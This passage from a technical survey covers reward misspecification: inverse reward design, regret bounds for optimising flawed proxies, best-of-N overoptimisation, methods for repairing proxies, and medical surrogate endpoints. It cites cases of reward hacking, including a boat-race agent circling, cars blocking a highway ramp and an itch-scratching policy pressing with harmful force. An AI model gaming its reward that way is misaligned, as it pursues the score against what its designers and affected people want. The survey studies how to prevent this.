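Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the initial state, the average features of the training behavior, and a measure of the total reward available over all trajectories. The training behavior worked best. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In the lava example, the training behavior is a safe reference because it never touched lava, so subtracting its average features cannot hide the uncertainty about lava.

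The planner can also find the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole trajectory. This is more cautious, since a different set of weights can apply to each tile, and it proved much more robust. The likely reason is that the robot has only a sample of possible weights, which may not include a single set that gives every terrain a low reward. The step-by-step method doesn't need one, because a different set can supply the worst case for each terrain.

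### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a family of random grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, under four conditions.

| Condition | What the robot perceives | How the proxy fails |
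|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | The designer never considered the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each | The sensors agree in training, but lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per tile, distributed differently for each terrain | A linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary reward |
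| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to assign lava to one of the three |

In the last two conditions, the intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and there was no indicator for lava.

The paper plots the shares as bars without giving their values. In the first two conditions, the robot reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often entered it. The pattern was much the same with raw observations. Lava produced unusual combinations of the 50 numbers. Reward functions that penalize such combinations fit the designer's choice as well as the written reward did, so the worst-case planner avoided lava.

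All methods did worse with classifier features. The literal robot entered lava more often because every lava tile was classified separately, so there was a fair chance that at least one would be mistaken for the target. Inference did worse because the proxy was now a linear function of the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behavior and work out where that reward was uncertain. Finding such a reward is much easier with raw observations.

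### How far the premises hold

The likelihood assumes that the proxy leads to nearly optimal behavior in training. This fails for the boat race, because the agent circled the lagoon in the same game it trained on. If OpenAI had supplied the score as the proxy and that game as the training world, the inference would have counted the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, and none of the benchmarks they use meets the assumption. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier findings that practitioners struggle to write rewards even for a much simpler task, a version of the grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues used.

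The robot must also know which situations the designer considered. Suppose it wrongly believes that the designer tested the map with the lava shortcut, saw the robot drive through the lava and was content. If β = 1 and the possible written weights are −10, 0 and +1, the probability that lava has a true weight of −10 falls from one third to less than 1 percent. The robot would be almost certain that lava is harmless, and even a worst-case planner might have no sampled weight under which lava is harmful.

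The robot can also be wrong about which options the designer had. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a written reward, like demonstrations and other human feedback, as a choice from a set of options that the robot interprets through the behavior it leads to. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that the robot has to guess this set for written rewards and demonstrations. In one of their simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. In the worst case, a robot can infer the opposite of the true reward, though other mistakes about the set cancel out on average.

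Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider a designer who misunderstands how the world works. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, and the designer confuses the two. They argue that no reward function can then be right both in the designer's model and in the real world, which would rule out inverse reward design. But this holds only if the reward attaches to the switches, since a reward for reaching the safe state would be right in both. The more serious problem is that if the designer rewards the wrong switch, a robot that knows where it leads will infer that the designer prefers the unsafe state.

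The error model is simple too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it treats mistakes as independent, whereas real designers may have systematic biases. Research on inferring rewards from demonstrations gives some idea of how much this matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is adversarial, since it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data. If log π(a | s; θ), the log-probability of each action, is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ with constant c, they obtain

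E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* the true one and D the average divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed behavior. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter bound. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than irrationality itself did.

Finally, the set of candidate rewards must include something close to the true one. If the robot represented terrain only by its red, green and blue color values, probably no weighted sum of those values would penalize lava and treat the other terrains correctly, so more evidence about the weights would not help.

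### Asking the designer again

A finished reward function reveals only which behavior the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the agent ask about suboptimal behavior. In the paper's example, Alice tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the nonstop flight for $7, which is the right choice in training. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. The agent then asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the agent infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

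Each such question is a small reward design problem, so the agent updates its beliefs with the same likelihood as before, except that Z(w) is now a short sum over the options in the question. The agent picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about r*, excluding questions whose answers are uncertain only because the designer would choose at random. The agent can eventually learn the designer's complete ranking of the proxies from pairwise comparisons, but a single choice from the full set reveals only the best one.

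Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight bookings with 20 features per flight and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than repeated choices from the full set, although the full set was better for the first question. Selecting the small questions instead of drawing them at random improved the results further and often identified the true reward. The agent could also learn a true reward that contained products of features while asking only about weighted sums. But if it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but still had high regret.

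The designer in these tests was a program that answered according to the assumed likelihood. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that no question can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If that environment has no lava, for example, two rewards that differ only in the weight they give lava lead to the same trajectory, so the designer's choice between them can't reveal that weight.

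Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, change the designer's task instead. A designer normally looks for one reward function that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In independent reward design, the designer writes a separate function for each environment, and the robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

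P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

The product assumes that each function depends only on r* and its own environment. If a designer carries the same misconception from one environment to the next, this assumption fails and the robot becomes too confident in the misconception.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. On average, writing separate functions took 51.4 percent less time than writing a single function and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Part of the benefit could have come from the inference alone, so they also applied it to the single function. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate functions still did better in both studies.

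The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. It largely disappeared with two, where the trade-offs are trivial, and with all five, where each environment is as hard as the whole task. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were shown the trajectory they had to produce, so the studies tested whether people can turn a known behavior into weights, not whether they know which behavior they want.

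### Later uses

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses the missing lava more directly by having the robot choose new environments. The designer writes a reward, and the robot updates its beliefs using the likelihood from inverse reward design, then proposes the environment in which a revised reward would be most informative. In a simulated driving task, this reduced regret faster than proposing random environments or those with the most obstacles close to the car. One proposed scene was a nearly empty road on which the current reward made the car crash. Fourteen robotics experts ended up with fewer violations, such as collisions, when they used this method than when they used either alternative. The robot can only propose environments from a set it already has, so the method can address the missing lava only if lava occurs somewhere in that set.

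Recent work on automated reward design mostly searches for a better proxy and does not infer r*. In *RDA* (2026), a language model writes reward functions to find the one whose trained policy scores highest for following an instruction, and this score takes the place of the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods. Iterative and inverse reward design are both abbreviated IRD, but they treat a written reward very differently. In the paper's tests of walking and crawling humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies got more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although it once pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

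*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats r* as unknown and random, but assumes that, given r*, the proxy is independent of the environment. Inverse reward design assumes the opposite, that the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind, and it gets its information about lava from this assumption.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives language-model agents evidence from outside the reward. After every few attempts, the agent revises its written rules using the visible rewards and the one-bit warnings it received for dangerous steps. In a grid where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median hidden score of 43 with the warnings and 35 without them. The warnings were computed from the hidden reward, so in practice someone would need to recognize danger when it occurs, though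 not foresee it.

### Whether regret can be bounded

None of these works proves a regret bound for inverse reward design, and He and Dragan list the lack of formal guarantees among the limits of their method. The lava example shows why a single written reward is not enough for such a bound. The robot has the same evidence whether lava is worth −10 or +1. Taking the shortcut loses 5 per trip in the first case, and taking the detour loses 6 in the second. Even if the robot picks between the routes at random with the best possible odds, it loses at least 30/11, or about 2.7, per trip on average in one of the two cases. If it observes only the proxy reward, further trips give it no new information, so its worst-case regret grows linearly with the number of trips.

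If w* is among the weights the worst-case planner considers, the robot is guaranteed to earn at least the worst-case value of its plan, which is −8 here. A minimum this low still allows high regret. If the planner minimized worst-case regret, its choice would not depend on the zero point, but if it had to pick one route, it would take the shortcut, since its worst-case regret would be 5 instead of 6.

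A bound would require that the true reward be among the candidates, that the designer's error rate be known, that every feature that matters after deployment vary in some situation the designer judges, and that the new environments be limited in some way. Hong and colleagues observe that no bound on performance is possible without knowledge of the test environment, because in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss. For regret to be sublinear, the evidence must also keep arriving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a sublinear bound for a variant of their method, which corrects a proxy using people's preferences between trajectories. The bound requires finitely many states and actions, a true return that is linear in known features, and a person who keeps answering questions.

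## How much is lost by optimising an inaccurate reward function

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about r*, but most systems maximize the written reward itself. How much true reward this loses depends more on where the written reward is wrong than on the average size of its errors.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose that the proxy r̂ is within ε of r* in every state. Write G*(π) for the expected discounted true return of a policy π, and Ĝ(π) for its expected discounted proxy return. The rewards differ by at most ε on each step, so the returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. Then

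G*(π*) ≤ Ĝ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĝ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ G*(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π̂ maximizes the proxy return, and the outer steps switch between the true return and the proxy return. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. For ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 10, and the maximum possible return is 100.

The bound can't be improved. If an agent can stay in a state worth 0.55 or in one worth 0.45, errors of 0.05 can make both look like 0.5. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.1 on every step, or 10 in total. Whether 10 is a small loss depends on the task. If the best policy averages only 0.1 per step, its return is 10, and the agent could lose all of it without exceeding the bound.

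A further assumption is that the proxy is accurate even in states that nobody has ever visited. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects this assumption, as Everitt and colleagues did, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

### Errors that are small on average

A designer can estimate the average error from a sample, but not the largest error. Suppose there are 1,000 states with true rewards of 0, 0.001, 0.002, up to 0.999, and the agent can stay in any of them. The proxy is right in 999 states but gives the worst state a reward of 1 instead of 0. The average error is then 0.001. If the error were at most 0.001 in every state, the loss would be at most 0.2 out of 100. Here, the agent settles in the overrated state and earns no true reward, while the best policy earns 99.9. Staying in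 a randomly chosen state would earn about 50.

Common checks would probably not reveal the problem. The correlation between r̂ and r* across the 1,000 states is 0.994. A designer who compared the two in 100 randomly chosen states would miss the error nine times in ten.

A small average error can still include a large error in a single state. If every state makes up at least a share p of the test data, an average error below pε guarantees that the error in every state is below ε. With 1,000 equally common states and ε = 0.05, the average error would have to be below 0.00005 to give this guarantee. For a language model's possible answers, p is so small that no realistic test could meet this condition.

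### Hackable proxies

Another approach is to look for a proxy that can never mislead, however the agent optimizes it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ with

Ĝ(π) < Ĝ(π′) and G*(π) > G*(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can choose at random, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while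 always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom nine times out of ten, has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward r* does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result.

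1. Suppose that the pair is unhackable and that neither reward gives all policies the same return. Then some policy is the best under both rewards, and some policy is the worst under both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest.
3. Any other policy has the same true return as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same proxy return as the mixture with some λ = β.
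4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable.
5. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result still holds if we consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return. But unhackable proxies that differ meaningfully from r* always exist if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, as the robot did before it could act at random.

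Hackability doesn't measure how much true return an agent loses, though. A proxy within ε of r* in every state is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as r* does, yet optimizing it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, even if no agent would find them. Their example is a policy that solves climate change, which a robot would have to find while learning to wash dishes.

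### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model r̂ scores highest, is simple enough for an exact analysis of the loss. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the true reward r* of a comparison policy minus that of the chosen answer. The algorithm never observes r*.

Let ρ² be the average squared error of the reward model over the answers that the language model normally writes. Since selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, the average error of the selected answers is at most √N · ρ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

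C log(1/ρ) / N + √N · ρ

once N is well above C. The coverage C measures how rare the comparison policy's answers are. If that policy picks evenly from the best 1 percent of the model's answers, C is 100. More samples shrink the first term, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. They increase the second term, because an overrated answer is more likely to be among them too. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret really does grow as √N · ρ, apart from logarithmic factors.

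If the 1,000 states now stand for 1,000 equally likely answers, one of which is overrated, then ρ is about 0.032.

| Answers drawn (N) | Average proxy reward of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Huang and colleagues measured the same pattern on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They drew answers from several language models and chose among them with an openly available reward model. As the number of answers, N, grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score of the chosen answers kept rising.

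They also prove that for any selection algorithm, some combination of true reward and reward model leads to a regret of at least ¼ √C · ρ. With C = 100 and ρ = 0.032, this lower bound is about 0.08. Best-of-N can't always get close to the bound, even with the best choice of N. When C is modest, its worst-case regret is of order ρ^(2/3), while the bound is of order ρ. For ρ = 0.032, these are 0.1 and 0.032, ignoring constants.

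The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It computes a cutoff score from a first batch of answers, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. An answer just above the cutoff is rarely accepted, but even the top-scoring answer has only a limited chance of being the one returned. In the example, a cutoff of about 0.92 gives an average true reward of about 0.95, and drawing more answers does not reduce it. However, the best cutoff depends on C and ρ, which the designer usually doesn't know.

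Random noise has a similar effect. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add noise to each score before picking the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With their choice of noise, the method is equivalent to soft best-of-N. For many samples, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its usual probability times exp(r̂/σ), where σ is the scale of the noise. The regret is then of order

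σC + ρ²/σ + √C · ρ.

Too much noise discards the information in the scores, while too little leads to choosing the overrated answer. In the example, σ = 0.032 gives an average true reward of about 0.94 however many answers the model writes. The proof assumes normally distributed errors and a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/σ. In the example that would be around 10¹⁴ samples, although a few thousand are enough.

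All these figures are for a single answer. If a service uses the same reward model for T prompts, the total regret grows linearly with T.

### Staying close to familiar behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it fits the behavior they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with r* over the states and actions that occur under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive as people do. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe how self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the ramp so that other vehicles can't merge onto the highway.

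Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy and choose the policy that does best against the least favorable one. Let m be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. Let χ² measure how far the policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the base policy. The policy's gain in true reward, again in standard deviations, is then at least

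r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

In the example with 1,000 states, suppose the base policy spends equal time in each. A policy that divides its time equally among k of them has χ² = 1000/k − 1. If the agent stays in the overrated state, χ² is 999 and m is 1.73, so the formula guarantees only a gain of −1.73 standard deviations, which corresponds to the true reward of 0 that the agent gets. If the agent instead divides its time equally among the 100 states with the highest observed rewards, much as a quantilising agent might, χ² is 9 and m is 1.56. The formula then guarantees a true reward of at least 0.87, and the actual value is 0.94.

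The designer needs a value of r to set the penalty. An estimate from 100 random states would show a perfect correlation (r = 1) nine times in ten. The penalty would then vanish, and the agent would go straight to the overrated state. The guarantee also requires that the agent visit only states and actions that occur under the base policy, because elsewhere the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

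In experiments, staying close to the base policy helps. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training. Penalising changes in which states the agent reaches and what it does there worked better than the more common penalty on changes in its choice of actions, because a slightly different action can lead to very different states. Liu and colleagues compared their worst-case method with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, and theirs had higher worst-case returns.

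### How many bits a safe proxy needs

An agent with no base policy to stay close to needs a proxy that is right about any outcome it might bring about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calculates how much information about r* such a proxy must contain. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy that maximizes the proxy. The theorem uses three quantities:

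- V, the average true reward below which the designer considers the result catastrophic;
- b, a baseline for optimizing a reward function that has nothing to do with r*, equal to the average true reward that results plus half its standard deviation;
- p, the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about.

If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and do not depend on which outcomes the agent can bring about, a proxy that keeps the average at V or above must carry at least

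(1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about r*. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability b.

The paper first proves a simple case in which each outcome is safe with a small probability b and only a share p of all outcomes is attainable. The proof gives every outcome one of 1/p labels at random. One label is then drawn at random, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer wrote the proxy before the draw, the proxy's top choice has to be safe for most labels. A top choice that is independent of r* would be safe with probability b, and raising that probability to V takes at least as many bits as the divergence. The labels cover different outcomes with independent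 rewards, so information about one label doesn't help with another, and the bits add up over all 1/p labels.

For V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. That is only about 290 kilobytes, less than most photographs, but a designer who supplies it by answering yes-or-no questions gives at most one bit per answer, and so would have to answer at least 2.33 million questions.

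The divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, a designer needs fewer than seven bits to single out a safe one, even if each outcome fills a terabyte. The paper, however, discusses much larger numbers. In its example, a coding agent manages an energy grid, and a single outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Writing down one such history could take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. For V = 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

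The independence assumption matters even more. Under it, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. The paper relaxes this assumption in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards the same within a group and independent between groups. Here p is the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. The paper argues that grouping makes little difference to the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But if each outcome is attainable independently, with a chance of one in a million, groups of 1,000 outcomes reduce the bound from 2.33 million bits to about 2,300. With groups of a million, the agent can reach a given group 63 percent of the time, and the bound is less than four bits.

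The theorem does not apply to rewards with a simple structure. For example, if r* is a weighted sum of 20 known features and each weight takes 32 bits, 640 bits describe it completely. The theorem is therefore strongest for preferences that nobody can summarize. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a similar hypothesis, without a formal bound, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In their view, reward models and automatic checkers compress complex human goals into simple scores, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training finds whichever is easier to produce.

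The paper also proves that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent that optimizes it only a little. The agent starts with a set of policies that are equally good as far as anyone knows, and multiplies the probability of each policy π by exp(λĜ(π)), so at λ = 0 it ignores the proxy. The average true return initially rises with λ, at a rate proportional to the variance of the true returns among these policies. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry, there is a proxy for which some positive λ gives a higher average true return than λ = 0. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

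The 1,000 answers show both effects, since multiplying each answer's probability by exp(λr̂) is the same as adding noise of scale 1/λ. The average true reward rises from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.89 at λ = 10 and 0.94 at λ = 32, then drops to 0.37 at λ = 1,000 and almost to zero at λ = 10,000. A designer can't use the theorem to decide where to stop increasing λ. The theorem also proves only that a suitable proxy exists, and the one in the proof is a scaled-down r* plus independent noise. If a proxy has systematic errors, optimising it might lower the true reward from the start.

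### Repairing the proxy

The theorem on bits applies to a proxy that the designer writes once and never changes. If a person can correct the proxy as the agent acts, the total regret need not grow linearly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written proxy and add a learned correction g:

r̂_new = r̂ + g.

In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, each with one from that policy and one from a reference policy. The person says which is better, and the agent updates g. If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the agent could raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. The method favors lowering the worse one's reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. Where the proxy agrees with the person, the method tries to leave it unchanged.

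This works well in the example with 1,000 states. A random check of 100 states would probably miss the overrated one, but an agent that maximizes the proxy goes there immediately. A single comparison with almost any other state then exposes the error.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build on results for dueling bandits to show that, for a version of the method that also explores systematically, regret in true reward grows no faster than order √T over T rounds. The bound assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the difference in their true returns. It also contains a factor κ that grows exponentially with the size of the returns, because a preference that is almost certain gives little information about the size of D. If returns can be as high as 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound is uninformative until well over a million rounds.

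The version used in the experiments leaves out the systematic exploration, so the √T bound does not apply to it. It has only a weaker guarantee, that the policy will be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, and this requires the person's preferences to be free of error and follow a particular rule. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and tomato watering, with preferences supplied by a program that knew r*, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again, so the repair had not removed every error.

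### Errors that do no harm

Errors can also be large and harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how policy-gradient training, the standard method for language models, responds to different errors. In their simplest model, each answer y has a score that determines its probability π(y), and training changes the score at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

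An answer gains score only if its reward is above the current average, and it gains faster if the model already writes it often.

Some errors therefore hardly matter. If a bad answer's reward is too high but still below the initial average, the answer generally doesn't become more likely. An error in the reward of a very rare answer also has little effect, because π(y) is tiny. But the proof of this second result holds only if the answer's probability is exponentially small in the length of training. It also doesn't rule out harm from best-of-N with a large N, which finds such rare, overrated answers.

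Other errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre answer's score at a rate of 0.372 and the best answer's at only 0.0144, so the model learns to write the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the probability of the best answer rises extremely slowly.

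If the proxy also gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward is −0.98. The best answer's score then rises at a rate of 0.0198 and the mediocre one's falls, so the model moves toward the best answer from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at first. The proxy's error is 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so large that the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) gives no reassurance. The proof assumes that raising one answer's score doesn't directly affect the others. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning the mediocre one need not delay learning the best one.

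In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once, where an instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, raising its score without ever doing the whole task, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, half points succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

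It is hard to judge a reward model by its accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains in true reward, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. A measure of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually predicted these gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

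## Why regret analysis rarely asked whether the reward is right

Most theorems about wrong rewards date from 2017 or later, although regret analysis is decades older. Four explanations for the delay seem plausible. Early papers, surveys and reviews show what researchers assumed about the reward but not why, so in each explanation the link between the assumption and the delay is an inference.

### Rewards that were the goal itself

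In the problems that started bandit theory, the payoff was what people actually wanted. In 1933, Thompson proposed shifting patients toward the treatment that seemed better while a trial was running. *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview with the statistician Don Berry, quotes Thompson's hope of saving "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". If a success means that the patient recovers, a doctor doesn't need to distinguish the measured reward from the true one.

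Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, used two coins of unknown bias. A player chooses one of them for each toss and gets $1 for every head. One simple rule is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails. If the coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the player wins in the long run

(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β)

dollars per toss. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 this is 52 cents, so the player loses 8 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin. A player who alternates loses 10 cents. Robbins showed that the loss under the switching rule never exceeds about 17.2 cents, whatever the coins, while alternating can lose up to 50. He also gave a rule whose average loss tends to zero, which today's theory would call sublinear regret. The player tosses each coin at certain fixed times, which become rarer and rarer, and otherwise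 tosses the coin with the higher average so far.

Robbins attributed the loss to "ignorance of the true state of affairs", meaning not knowing which coin is better. The player wants the same dollars he observes, so one symbol can stand for both. When Robbins warned that it is often better to have "reasonably good solutions of the proper problems than optimum solutions of the wrong problems", he was arguing against formulations such as testing whether two coins differ when the aim is to win as much as possible.

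Lykouris and colleagues call online advertising a major application of bandits. In pay-per-click advertising, the platform earns money when a user clicks, so a click is a true reward for the platform, but for an advertiser who wants to sell something, it is only a sign that a sale may follow.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

One weakness of this explanation is that in medicine the payoff was often not the goal. Survival can take years to observe, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier event or measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. Surrogates can also be cheaper or less invasive to measure. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the standard example of a good surrogate. Lowering it brings no immediate benefit, but many studies have shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke.

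They can also be badly wrong. The first two cases below come from Ellenberg, the third from *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, and the last from *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| High-dose diethylstilbestrol for prostate cancer | Tumors shrank more and the disease progressed later | Worse survival |
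| Drugs against irregular heartbeat after a heart attack | Fewer irregular heartbeats | More deaths |
| A nitric oxide synthase inhibitor for severe sepsis | More patients out of shock after 72 hours | More deaths |
| Rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes | Lower blood glucose | More hospital stays for heart failure |

The prostate results appeared in 1973 and the heartbeat results in 1989, well before the modern theory of adversarial bandits. Laboratory markers can also fail to reflect a real benefit. Ellenberg mentions a drug for a rare immune disease that protected patients from serious infections without changing the markers that were supposed to explain its benefit.

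Statisticians also worked out when a surrogate is safe. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. It is enough that S is informative about T and that the treatment affects T only through S:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Correlation between S and T does not guarantee this. In the two-advert example, suppose that only visitors who click can buy. Clicks and purchases are then correlated for both adverts. But 20 percent of visitors who click on advert A buy, compared with 62.5 percent for advert B. The chance of a purchase after a click depends on the advert, so the condition fails, and ranking the adverts by click rate puts them in the wrong order.

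Surrogates are also common. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* reports that between 17 and 78 percent of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. According to *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, the US Food and Drug Administration has relied on surrogates about 194 times since 1992 to approve cancer drugs. About a third of these approvals were the first to use that surrogate for that type of cancer. Trials that rely on surrogates overestimate a treatment's benefit by more than 40 percent on average, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

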